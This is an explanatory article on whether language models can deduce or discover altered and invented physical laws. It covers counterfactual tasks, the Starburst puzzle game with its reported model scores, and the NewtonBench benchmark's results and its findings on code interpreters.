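# Can frontier language models reason about physical laws they have never seen?

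## What does it mean to reason about a law of physics one has never seen?

Since about 2023, researchers have been testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on laws that do not hold in the real world. They alter or invent a law of nature, describe or simulate a small world that obeys it, and test whether the model can use the law or discover it. The tests address a dispute about what the models' success in ordinary physics shows. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65 to 74% and the best models now exceed 90%, according to *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Critics say the models are repeating what they learned from textbooks. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), for instance, argues that language models extrapolate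 from patterns in their training data and do not carry out advanced reasoning. Made-up laws are meant to settle the dispute because no textbook contains them.

### What a correct answer leaves open

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the values slightly whenever a prediction is off. After training, the values stay fixed, and the model writes one fragment at a time. Any ability it has to use Newton's laws comes largely from text about them, which includes many derivations, worked exercises and answer keys.

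A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Developers first train the model on examples that each contain a problem, written reasoning and a final answer. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

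So the name describes a kind of training. Whether the resulting model reasons in the everyday sense is disputed, and the steps it writes out don't settle the question, because a tidy derivation can rest on a surface cue. Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models to find a route through a branching network, showing them the successful route each time but never the reason for choosing one branch over another. The models became highly confident at the forks, including those where they chose wrongly, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning easily changed their choice of branch.

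A school exercise might ask how far a 2-kilogram body, starting from rest and without friction, travels in 4 seconds under a constant force of 6 newtons. The answer is 24 metres. A model might answer correctly because that exact exercise and its solution were in its training text, because it fitted the new numbers into a pattern from hundreds of similar exercises, or because it worked the distance out from Newton's second law. An examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell which. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, makes the general point that accuracy cannot, even in principle, separate understanding from earlier exposure to similar problems, and that a longer exam of the same sort does not help.

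The most basic form of the problem is contamination, where a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. People post test questions and solutions online, and later training data can include them. Test designers can keep questions private or generate new ones. Wiemann and colleagues do both. A simulator produces their data on demand, and they have published the details of only 11 of their 22 invented worlds. New questions protect against memorised answers, but much less against memorised methods. A model given a new block with a new mass and a new force can still use a method it learned in training, so the test has to change the rule as well as the numbers.

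### One world, four tasks

Zhang built a test world in which force determines a body's speed instead of its acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. (F is the force, m the mass, v the speed, and a the rate at which the speed changes.) We can apply this rule to the earlier school exercise, in which a force of 6 acts on a mass of 2 for 4 seconds (units omitted).

Suppose a force of 6 pushes a body of mass 2, initially at rest, for 4 seconds. Under F = ma, the acceleration is 6 ÷ 2 = 3, so the speed rises by 3 each second to reach 12, and the body travels ½ × 3 × 4² = 24 units. Under F = mv, the speed is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 throughout the push, so the body travels 3 × 4 = 12 units. When the push ends, the body keeps moving at 12 units a second under F = ma but stops immediately under F = mv.

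| Duration of the push | Distance if F = ma | Distance if F = mv |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 6 | 6 |
| 4 seconds | 24 | 12 |
| 8 seconds | 96 | 24 |

An examiner can set four different tasks with this material. The ordinary exercise, in which F = ma holds, requires only **recall** of a known law and a standard way of using it.

A **deduction** task asks what follows from a given rule. Here the examiner states that F = mv and asks for the distance. The arithmetic is easier than under Newton's law, so if a model finds the question hard, the likely reason is that nearly every similar passage in its training text supports the Newtonian answer, 24. Wrong answers are useful here because a model that replies "24" has used Newton's law instead of the stated one.

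**Induction** is inferring a general rule from particular observations. To test it, the examiner, Zhang, withholds the law F = mv and describes observations in everyday language. A block under a steady pull moves at a constant speed from the very start and stops the moment the pull ends. Doubling the pull doubles the speed, and a block twice as heavy moves half as fast. Zhang also describes a block adrift in open space, touching nothing, that stops when the push ends. This counters the objection that some hidden resistance, like that on a block dragged through treacle, could explain the other observations and leave F = ma intact. Any finite set of observations fits more than one rule, so much of the work in an inductive test, including the puzzle game Starburst, is noticing which rival rules still fit.

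The remaining task is **choosing experiments**, in which the solver has to decide what to try without a prepared list. Suppose it pushes the body for two seconds and measures the distance. Both laws predict 6, so the measurement can't distinguish them, however precise it is. If the solver does not know the mass, a single reading of 12 at four seconds can't distinguish them either, because F = ma also gives 12 for a body of mass 4. Readings at two different times would, because doubling the time doubles the distance if F = mv and quadruples it if F = ma. Letting go of the body would be a faster test, since it stops immediately if F = mv and keeps moving if F = ma.

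A solver may be good at drawing conclusions from well-chosen data but poor at choosing the data. Wiemann and colleagues test for this by comparing scores in two modes. In the standard mode, the model picks the starting positions, velocities and charges of test particles, along with the times of measurement. In the other, the program draws the starting conditions at random from a grid, and the model still has to find the law. Any gap between the two scores reflects the model's choice of experiments.

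People who can apply every formula they are given may never discover one, and there is no reason to expect a model with one of the four abilities to have the others. A claim that a model can or cannot "reason about new physics" therefore means little unless we know which task the model attempted.

### Where the method came from

The physics tests alter a familiar rule to separate reasoning from recall. They borrow this method from outside physics, from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024. The paper describes a task as a function that turns an input into an output and also depends on a "world", the background conditions that people usually take for granted. Ordinary tests vary the input, but Wu and colleagues kept the general procedure and varied the world, and they called the results counterfactual tasks.

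In one of the eleven tasks, the model had to add numbers in bases other than ten. In another, it had to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. A chess task swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. A model with a general procedure should do about as well under the altered conditions as under the usual ones, while a model whose procedure is tailored to the usual conditions should do worse when they change.

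The score could also drop because the model didn't understand the altered rule, so Wu and colleagues paired each task with an easy comprehension check, such as asking which number follows a given one in base nine. Or the altered task might be harder. The researchers tried to match the difficulty but conceded that an objective measure of it may not exist. They also had no human scores to compare with the models', so their view that people could adapt, given enough time, is a hypothesis.

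Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two-digit addition in base nine, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42. Prompted to work step by step, the March 2023 version of the model got 98.2% of additions right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine, although it passed the comprehension check for base nine 90% of the time. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base-nine accuracy rose to 88.4%, so it could carry out the procedure but did not do so reliably without help. These results are historical and don't indicate how a model of late 2026 would score. Wu and colleagues also found that models which did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the altered ones, and they concluded that reasoning and reciting are ends of a continuum.

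Other papers draw harsher conclusions from the same kind of evidence. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* argues from the drop that models can classify and imitate examples but cannot apply knowledge in a new setting. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar test on two small models trained by reinforcement learning. When a problem's premises contradicted familiar facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion adjustable values, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that models default to reciting. These large drops show a pull towards the familiar answer, but "cannot" is too strong, because an accuracy of 88.4% after sixteen examples is hard to reconcile with inability, and models this small are weak evidence about much larger ones.

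A model's measured ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 tries at each of a large set of arithmetic problems in base ten and base seven, with numbers of up to ten digits. The smallest model got 8% of the three-digit additions in base seven right on the first try, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 tries. A low first-try score can therefore hide considerable ability, though an ability that shows up only about once in a dozen tries is unreliable. Even with 32 tries, the models left an average of 40% of the base-seven multiplications unsolved, while they solved every base-ten addition. Part of that gap exists because multiplication is harder than addition, so the unfamiliar base doesn't explain all of it.

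### How new is a new law?

Wu and colleagues stated the altered rule in the prompt, which makes their tests deductive. They chose rules that were unusual but not unknown; base nine, for example, appears in many textbooks. Tests with invented physics often withhold the rule, and they vary widely in how much the rule differs from familiar ones.

The smallest departure from a known law is a changed constant. If Newton's law becomes F = 3ma, a force of 6 on a mass of 2 gives an acceleration of 1, and the body travels 8 units from rest in four seconds. Once the solver has measured that factor, everything else in the textbook still works. A changed formula such as F = mv is a larger departure, because distance under a constant force now grows in proportion to time rather than time squared, which no choice of constant in F = ma can reproduce.

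The variables may be unfamiliar too. For example, a solver might be given bodies with two properties called "tint" and "grain" and have to find out which of them, if either, acts as mass. Wiemann and colleagues complain that earlier physics benchmarks typically supply the relevant variables and do little to test the conceptual part of discovery.

A hidden ingredient, which affects the observations without appearing in them, is harder still. Researchers call this latent structure. In the F = mv world, a body should stand still once nothing pushes it. If it creeps to the left anyway, either the law is wrong or something unseen is pushing it. Some of the worlds that Wiemann and colleagues built contain invisible particles or an extra dimension of space.

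The far end of the range is a new concept. The equations may already exist without the idea that makes sense of them. Wiemann and colleagues give the example of the Lorentz transformations, the formulas that relate measurements of space and time made by observers in relative motion. Physicists had derived them to account for electromagnetic phenomena before Einstein recognised that they follow from one principle, the constancy of the speed of light. A solver could use the formulas to predict every measurement and still lack the principle, so scoring predictions alone would not show whether the solver had found it.

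All these grades describe the change as its designer sees it, and the order of difficulty may be different for a model. The models that Wu and colleagues tested generally did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten, likely because bases 8 and 16 are more common in the training text. F = mv may also be partly familiar to a model. No textbook teaches it as a universal law, but a small particle in thick syrup moves at a speed proportional to the force on it, and the training text very probably describes this. Wu and colleagues admit that they could not be certain how rare their altered conditions were in the training data, and that performance might drop more under conditions that never appeared there. When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders can only estimate how new a law is to the model.

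## What is Starburst, and how far have models got in it?

Starburst is a text-based puzzle game set in an invented universe. The player receives observations of the universe's sky and must work out the laws that govern the objects in it, so the game is mainly a test of induction. Chapin Lenthall-Cleary created it in the summer of 2024 and began testing language models on it late that year. The fullest account is Lenthall-Cleary's April 2026 blog post, *Starburst: Unsaturated Since Summer 2024*. A test is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish them, and Starburst was still far from that point in April 2026.

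Lenthall-Cleary designed Starburst for people rather than machines. In March 2024, Lenthall-Cleary and a friend, Cole Gaboriault, began researching human intelligence, particularly how people's impressions of someone's intelligence relate to that person's results on mental tasks. Their first test disappointed them. Starburst grew out of two series of novels Lenthall-Cleary was then reading. *Orthogonal* is set in a universe with different physics, and in *The Three-Body Problem* characters try to make sense of a system of three stars inside a video game.

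Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault write in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* (2025) that Starburst players need basically no background in mathematics or physics, and that such a background does not even seem to help. The game's design reflects their objection to using IQ tests on models, which is that those tests reward knowledge and models have a superhuman amount of it. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 136 on a Mensa Norway IQ test, a result they regard as comically inflated. A well-read player should have much less of an advantage in a game about an unknown universe.

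### From slopes to a map

The game runs in turns, which are grouped into technological eras. Each turn gives the player new observations, and each new era brings better instruments, which make the laws easier to find. At any point the player can propose a solution or keep collecting data. The score is the era in which the player solves the game, so lower is better.

In the first nine eras, most observations are lists of slopes. A slope is an object's height divided by its horizontal distance from the observer. The lists leave out some objects and don't identify the ones they include, and the player has limited means of checking whether sightings on successive turns are of the same object. The player also has to choose how to observe, such as where to point a telescope. In era 10, the player instead gets a full map and a catalogue that gives every object a permanent label.

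The map discards much of the information about where objects are. In an invented example, the list for one turn contains two sightings, at slopes of 1 and 2, and so does the list for the next turn. Both objects may have stayed where they were, they may have swapped places, or one may have dropped off the list and a third taken its place. Even if the player knows which object is which, a slope gives an object's direction but not its distance. An object 3 units up and 3 across has a slope of 1, and so does an object 300 up and 300 across, so something flying straight at the observer appears to stand still.

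With ten unlabelled objects, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the sightings on one turn with those on the next. Most are absurd, but to rule them out the player needs some idea of how objects move, which is what the player is trying to discover. So the player has to guess the law and the objects' identities together and see which combination fits the sightings over many turns.

A map and labels remove most of this work. The player can subtract an object's position on one turn from its position on the next to get its speed, compare successive speeds to see whether it accelerates, and look at what was nearby when it did. These measurements would distinguish F = mv from F = ma in the earlier example. Lenthall-Cleary considers the step between eras 10 and 9 the steepest in the game. At that step, the task changes from finding the truth in messy, incomplete data to something closer to explaining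 what is in plain view.

The steepness is partly accidental. Lenthall-Cleary made many design decisions after a couple of minutes' thought and, unlike with later games, did not adjust the starting conditions to make the difficulty rise smoothly. The era numbers therefore rank performances but don't measure the distance between them. Improving from era 10 to era 9 is probably a much larger advance than improving from era 17 to era 16.

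The original game had 13 eras. When Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault tested language models in late 2024, including the best then available, none could solve it even in era 13, with every instrument unlocked. The game couldn't rank models that all failed it, so Lenthall-Cleary added seven easier eras, the last of which almost any person would find trivial.

### Two ways to test a model

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault at first tested models one era at a time, giving them only that era's data and asking for the laws. A model's score was the earliest era it could solve. The model never had to decide whether to answer or wait, or sort through data from harder eras that it couldn't use. Lenthall-Cleary describes this as hand-holding that arguably gave models an unfair advantage. The intention was to make weak reasoning the most likely cause if a model still failed.

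The procedure changed with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The model now receives five turns of data at a time and chooses between proposing a solution and asking for five more turns. This is close to the game people play, where much of the skill is knowing when the evidence is good enough. A model that answers too soon is likely to be wrong, but waiting too long takes it into a later era and worsens its score.

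According to Lenthall-Cleary, models at the level of Opus 4.6 or above did at least as well under the new procedure as under the old one. That supports the view that they no longer needed the help. It also means scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, since some of the improvement could come from the procedure.

In the published accounts, neither procedure fixes how many tries a model gets, which matters for borderline results. Lenthall-Cleary writes that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, could "occasionally" solve era 16. If a model solves an era one time in ten, it has a 27% chance of at least one success in three tries and an 88% chance in twenty. The same model could get different scores depending on how many tries the tester allows, as with the base-seven additions that Liu and colleagues set.

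### The reasoning threshold

The first results were poor. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main models before o1, solved the game in era 17. Lenthall-Cleary thought this confirmed that language models could not reason even at the level of "a dumb person" and that talk of a near-term threat from AI was absurd.

Lenthall-Cleary suspected that knowledge alone could explain the successes in eras 16 and later. By era 17 the puzzle is very simple and of a kind that the models' training data presumably describes at length, so a model could recognise it and reply with the matching explanation. In Lenthall-Cleary's account, however, eras 15 and earlier contain a proper law of interaction between objects. This law almost certainly does not appear in the training data, and finding it takes some basic but new geometric reasoning.

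Lenthall-Cleary then asked what result would be convincing evidence of real reasoning, and agreed with Gaboriault that it would be solving the game at era 15. They named the boundary between eras 16 and 15 the reasoning threshold. In February 2025 Lenthall-Cleary predicted, "with low confidence", that o3 and other models of its generation would not get past it, and added that a model that did would be a massive cause for concern. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025, solved the game past the threshold.

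The testers chose the boundary beforehand, so they could not move it once a model had succeeded, and Lenthall-Cleary accepted the result. This makes the episode more informative than a score that somebody interprets afterwards. The prediction also came from a sceptic, who did not want it to fail.

It is less certain what the threshold measures. It separates reasoning from recall only if the law in era 15 is new to the models, and outsiders can't check this because they don't know the law. Even if no text states the law, the models may have been trained on something close enough to adapt, as may have happened with F = mv. A failure at era 15 also doesn't show that a model can't reason, because it might reason well enough to find an easier law. The crossing is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do something o3-mini could not, and moderate evidence that the difference was the ability to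 induce a novel law.

### The scores up to April 2026

The table gives the results that Lenthall-Cleary reports. OpenAI makes the GPT and o-series models, Google makes Gemini, and Anthropic makes Claude.

| Model | Date | Earliest era solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | First tests, from late 2024 | 17 |
| o1 | First tests, from late 2024 | 16, occasionally |
| GPT-3.5 | Tested around early February 2025 | 18 |
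| o3-mini | Tested around early February 2025 | 16, more reliably than o1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | Released 25 March 2025 | Past the reasoning threshold (15 or earlier) |
| Claude models before Opus 4.5 | Summer and autumn 2025 | 16, with growing reliability |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released 24 November 2025 | Past the reasoning threshold (exact era not given) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 | 10 |
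| Gemini Deep Think | By April 2026 | Not close to era 9 |

Lenthall-Cleary usually tests models that subscribers can use for about 20 dollars a month, and most of the models in the table are at that price. Gemini Deep Think is an exception, from Google's most expensive tier. The table may therefore understate what the strongest systems of each period could do, including unreleased ones.

Newer models have got further in Starburst. o3-mini got two eras further than GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, and a little over a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro got six eras further than o3-mini. The eras are unequal steps, so these differences can't give a rate of progress. Era 10 is within the original 13-era game, which no model could solve at all in late 2024.

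Through the summer and most of the autumn of 2025, Google, OpenAI and others kept overtaking one another while Anthropic's models stayed at era 16. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault wondered whether Anthropic was deliberately holding back the general intelligence of its public models. Lenthall-Cleary offers no evidence for this, and the gap could instead be due to companies training their models on different material, which makes results differ from one task to another. Claude Opus 4.5 then crossed the threshold and skipped an era, though it remained behind the best models. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to lead its price tier since the testing began.

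By April 2026 the leading model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved the game about as early in era 10 as a player can without having mostly worked out the laws beforehand, so it needed the map but very little data once it had it. Gaboriault had solved the game in era 6 and another friend in era 5, both without the map.

Lenthall-Cleary guessed that models would need another year or two to reach era 9, but would not have been shocked if they had done it within a few months, and recalled having been wrong about the previous barrier. As of October 2026, Lenthall-Cleary's list of posts showed no newer report of Starburst scores to test this guess against. Starburst's official leaderboard may include newer models, but no score for a model released after April 2026 has been found elsewhere. Era 10 is therefore the best known result from the spring of 2026, and it may not be the limit for models from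 that autumn.

### Could something other than reasoning hold the models back?

A model might fail in the harder eras because the game is long. The three people who completed it took 12, 14 and 48 hours. Language models generally do worse on long tasks than on short ones of similar difficulty, and their work often gets worse well before they reach their context limit. The first testing procedure did not remove this problem, because even a single era can involve a lot of data.

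To investigate, Lenthall-Cleary built two shorter games of the same kind, which take a person about two hours and four hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro saturated the two-hour game, but by April 2026 no model, including Gemini Deep Think, had saturated the four-hour one. Models seemed to do better relative to people on the shorter games, as we would expect if length were part of the problem.

Lenthall-Cleary nevertheless concludes that limited intelligence is an obstacle, citing the time horizons that the research organisation METR publishes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. Some models with horizons well over four hours failed to saturate either of the short games. Lenthall-Cleary argues that if these models can handle tasks of that length, the length of the games can't explain their failure.

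This argument is weaker than it looks. METR's tasks are mostly coding, as Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out, and a model that can stay on course through four hours' worth of programming may not be able to do so through four hours' worth of sky observations. METR also reports horizons at 50% and 80% reliability, so a model is expected to fail half or a fifth of the tasks at its horizon. The two short games may also differ in more than length. Lenthall-Cleary suggests that short games tend to give a very able player less room to stand out. With only one game of each length, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the length and how much from the difficulty of the laws. Testing models on a short game with a very hard law and a long game with an easy one would separate the two effects.

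Another possibility is that models are poor at acting and do better when given data. Starburst can't test this well because the player mostly watches, especially from era 10 onwards. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault therefore made a chemistry game in which the player mixes substances and sees how they react. It takes very roughly two to six hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in it but didn't saturate it, so at least one model could choose useful experiments in an unfamiliar setting. Lenthall-Cleary infers that models struggle with acting over long periods rather than with acting in general.

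A fourth game, about technology and engineering, could test that idea. Lenthall-Cleary expects it to take 50 to 100 hours or more, and no person had finished it more than a year after it was created. Lenthall-Cleary had not yet tried it on a model.

The two-hour game may be the most useful of these results for the question of novel laws. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the rules of a universe that its creator had never described in public, which is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat laws from textbooks. How much reasoning this took depends on how unusual the rules were, and Lenthall-Cleary has not published them.

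### Who has seen the answer?

The April 2026 post originally contained details of Starburst's hidden law. A commenter called abstractapplic, who also designs games about inferring rules, praised the work but objected that publishing a key part of the solution on a prominent website had made it less valuable. Models with web access could now look up that part, and AI companies could train later models on the page. The commenter would have asked to play the game but now knew part of the answer, and recommended deleting the passage for the sake of future readers.

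Lenthall-Cleary was not very worried that models had memorised Starburst's solution. Models did not do suspiciously worse on the companion games, which had certainly never been part of any model's training. Lenthall-Cleary also referred to evidence about which parts of the law models find easy, but offered to explain it only in private, and still removed the details out of caution. The largest of these was the explanation of why the late eras are so simple. The reasoning threshold depends on that claim, which readers now have to take on trust or ask about privately.

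The leak can't have inflated any score in the table, because Lenthall-Cleary ran all those tests before publishing the post. But copies of the deleted passage may survive, so if a model released after April 2026 does much better, there will be reason to suspect contamination. Comparing its Starburst score with its scores on the companion games could address that suspicion, provided that those games stay private and somebody publishes both sets of scores.

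The sources also seem to conflict on when the game became public. The same post gives January 2025 as the date when Lenthall-Cleary made Starburst "publicly available". Yet in a discussion under the 2025 post by Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, someone replying on their behalf said they had not published the game, though they had sent it to a few people who wanted to try it. That post mentions a version of Gemini from June 2025, so the reply came at least five months after the supposed release. The two statements are consistent if "available" means available on request. That reading also fits the April 2026 post, in which interested readers are invited to write to the author. Most likely, a small number of people have had the full game since early 2025, and the authors have never posted it openly.

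Starburst's creators kept it private for two reasons. If it were public, it could end up in models' training data, and AI companies could use a good test of reasoning as a training target and so build more capable models sooner. The creators thought a leaderboard would avoid both risks while still helping people forecast progress. They also considered releasing a short version of the game.

Keeping Starburst private protects the test but makes it hard to check. Wiemann and colleagues could publish half their worlds and keep the rest secret, but Starburst is a single universe, so revealing its law would make the whole test unusable. Having only one universe also means that each score depends on a single puzzle. A model that happened to find this law easy or hard would get a misleading score, and there is no second universe of the same length to average it out.

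The authors have also not written up the tests as a research paper, and their public accounts omit the exact prompts, the number of attempts for each model and the rules for judging whether a proposed law is correct. Without those rules, readers can't tell whether an answer that gets most of a law right but misses one part counts as correct. In an earlier post, shortly before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Lenthall-Cleary acknowledged that Starburst needed more robust data, especially for older Claude models.

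This is thin by Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's own standards. They argue that the designers of a test must report all the data they collect and make every effort to test people and models under similar conditions. The second procedure largely meets the demand for similar conditions, but Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault have not reported all their data. They explain that they work on this as a hobby, without funding, and that a playthrough can take a person 5 to 50 hours.

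They report that the game's ranking of models and people matched their intuitions and that newer models did steadily better. Agreement with intuition is weak support for the game, since people want such a test largely because they don't trust their intuitions about how clever a model is. The failed prediction of February 2025 is better support, because the game produced a result that its creator did not expect or want. Lenthall-Cleary had expected models to stop at the reasoning threshold.

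No outside group appears to have repeated any of the tests, although the authors share the game on request. A few dozen runs with a fixed number of attempts and a written marking scheme would show whether the scores can be reproduced.

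## Can models find a familiar law that has been altered?

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known laws of physics and tested whether eleven language models could find the new versions. The models had to choose which simulated experiments to run and infer the law from the results. NewtonBench is a public test with 108 hidden laws, a written marking rule and four runs of every model, whereas Starburst has one hidden universe and its creators have not published how they mark answers.

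### How NewtonBench works

Zheng and colleagues started from twelve laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, Hooke's law for springs, Snell's law for the bending of light and the formula for the speed of sound in a gas. Each alteration replaces an operation in a formula, such as a multiplication, or a number, such as an exponent. An easy version has one or two alterations, and the medium and hard versions each add one or two more. In this series for gravitation, F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

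| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Real law | F = G m₁m₂ / r² |
| Easy | F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′ (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′ (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

Each of the twelve laws has three such series, which makes 108 altered laws. The constant G becomes G′ because it needs new units to keep the two sides of the equation consistent.

Every altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model sets the masses and the distance and gets back the force. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, either simple or complex, and the model gets only the system's output. For the speed of sound, the simple system is a gas chamber with a wall. The model chooses the distance to the wall, the temperature and the properties of the gas, and gets back the time an echo takes to return. Given that the sound travels to the wall and back, the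 model can calculate the speed from the time and then look for the law behind it. The complex systems generally add more steps of this kind.

A model can run up to ten rounds of experiments with up to 20 sets of inputs in each, for a total of 200 measurements. Its instructions state that the physics may differ from ours and, in the main test, that the measurements contain no error. At the end, it submits the law it has inferred as a short program.

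A second language model then compares the submission with the true law. It ignores the values of constants and accepts any algebraically equivalent formula, but exponents must be exact, so r^2.02 does not count as r². On 120 test pairs of equations, it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. The share of laws that a tested model gets right is its symbolic accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also measure how well each submitted law predicts 5,000 new data points, because a wrong formula can still predict well.

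### How the eleven models did

The table gives symbolic accuracy in per cent. The averages cover all nine combinations of law difficulty and setting. A code interpreter lets the model write and run programs, for example to fit a curve to its measurements.

| Model | Easy law alone, no code | Hard law in a complex system, no code | Average, no code | Average with code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
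| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 40.3 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1 | 5.6 | 50.6 | 40.9 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 2.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 2.8 | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.9 | 0.7 | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 18.9 |
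| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.1 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 14.7 |

The three lowest-scoring models are the only ones that are not reasoning models. The other eight found most of the easy laws when the law was presented on its own, and their scores diverged only as the tasks got harder.

GPT-5 found hard laws almost as often as easy ones when they stood alone (88% and 90%). When a law was part of a complex system and GPT-5 had to work backwards through that system to find it, accuracy fell to 73% for easy laws and 40% for hard ones. The drop also varied with the kind of system. On average, the models found 68% of the heat-transfer laws in the simple setting and 3.3% in the complex one, while for the speed of sound, accuracy fell only from 60% to 45%.

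Recall alone can't explain the successes, because a model that recited the textbook law would get every task wrong. Zheng and colleagues also asked three models to guess the altered laws without any data. All three scored zero, even with a hint that the law was not the usual one. By contrast, GPT-4.1 solved 35% of the problems without data in LSR-Transform, an older test that rearranges known equations. The high scores on NewtonBench's easy laws are therefore good evidence that 2025 models could infer a formula from measurements they chose themselves.

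### Why the choice of measurements matters

In the easy version of gravitation above, force falls as distance to the power 1.5. Suppose a solver knows that the force falls as some power n of the distance, and has to find n from two readings. If the forces at distances r₁ and r₂ are F₁ and F₂, then

n = ln(F₁ / F₂) ÷ ln(r₂ / r₁)

With perfect instruments, measuring the force at any two distances is enough to find n. If each reading can be off by up to 5%, the worst case is that one is 5% too high and the other 5% too low, which changes the ratio of the forces by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.105. The logarithm of 1.105 is about 0.1, so the error in n can be as large as about 0.1 ÷ ln(r₂ / r₁). This maximum error shrinks as the ratio of the two distances grows.

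| Distances measured | Range of exponents that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.45 to 2.55 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.36 to 1.64 |
| 1 and 16 | 1.46 to 1.54 |

The solver can't even rule out the familiar inverse-square law from the readings at 1 and 1.1, however well it analyses them, but it can do so easily from the readings at 1 and 16, which use the same instrument and the same number of measurements.

Two readings taken far apart can't show whether the force varies as a power of distance at all. A force that falls exponentially could match the readings at distances 1 and 16 perfectly. At distance 4, though, the power law predicts 12.5% of the force at distance 1, and the exponential law predicts 44%. A third reading there would distinguish the two laws even with a 5% error.

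Current systems make this kind of mistake. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) analyses 31 archived runs in which AI systems built on three leading models tried to discover invented physical laws. In one run, the system experimented only under mild conditions, where a wrong law gives nearly the same results as the right one. The law it proposed predicted every unseen trajectory to within the measurement error, but the system had named the wrong force.

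Zheng and colleagues tested how measurement error affects one model, GPT-5-mini, at four noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.1. Even the lowest level reduced its symbolic accuracy by 12 to 16%. Symbolic accuracy kept falling as the noise increased, but the submitted laws still predicted new data about as well as before.

Some of that loss is unavoidable at high noise levels because the marking is so strict. A few of the hard laws have exponents such as e, which is about 2.718, and a solver with noisy data can't tell e from 2.7. But this doesn't explain the loss at the lowest noise level. If 0.0001 means a hundredth of a per cent of the reading, measurements at distances 1 and 16 would still fix the exponent to about four decimal places, so the loss would come from how GPT-5-mini collected or used the data. Since the researchers tested only one model, we don't know whether stronger ones are as sensitive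 to noise.

### Why a code interpreter can hurt

A code interpreter helped only the weaker models. All five models that averaged below 40% without it improved when they had it, and all six above 40% got worse.

GPT-4.1 shows why code helps a weak model. In one run without code, it had to find a gravitation law whose exponent had been changed from 2 to 1.5. It measured forces of 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8, a ratio of 2.83, or 2 to the power 1.5. An inverse-square law would give a ratio of 4, but GPT-4.1 submitted that law anyway. In another run, with code, it checked the inverse-square law against its data, saw that it did not fit, and wrote a program that tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found 1.5.

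Gemini 2.5 Flash did better without code on an altered law of heat transfer in which one exponent was 2.5. Without code, it found that doubling one input multiplied the result by about 5.7, calculated that 5.7 is roughly 2 to the power 2.5, and identified the law. With code, it wrote programs to test simple variants with an exponent of 2. When these failed, it submitted the textbook formula, which did not fit the data it already had.

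Zheng and colleagues explain the difference as a shift from exploration to exploitation, in which the model stops looking for new ideas and refines the one it has. They compared the number of exploratory phrases in the written reasoning, such as "What if" and "Alternatively", with the number of phrases such as "Confirm" and "Verify". When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed a single use of code, its share of exploratory phrases dropped sharply. The share stayed about the same for Qwen3-235B, whose performance did not suffer with code. GPT-5-mini used code more for fitting functions and less for basic arithmetic than GPT-4.1 did.

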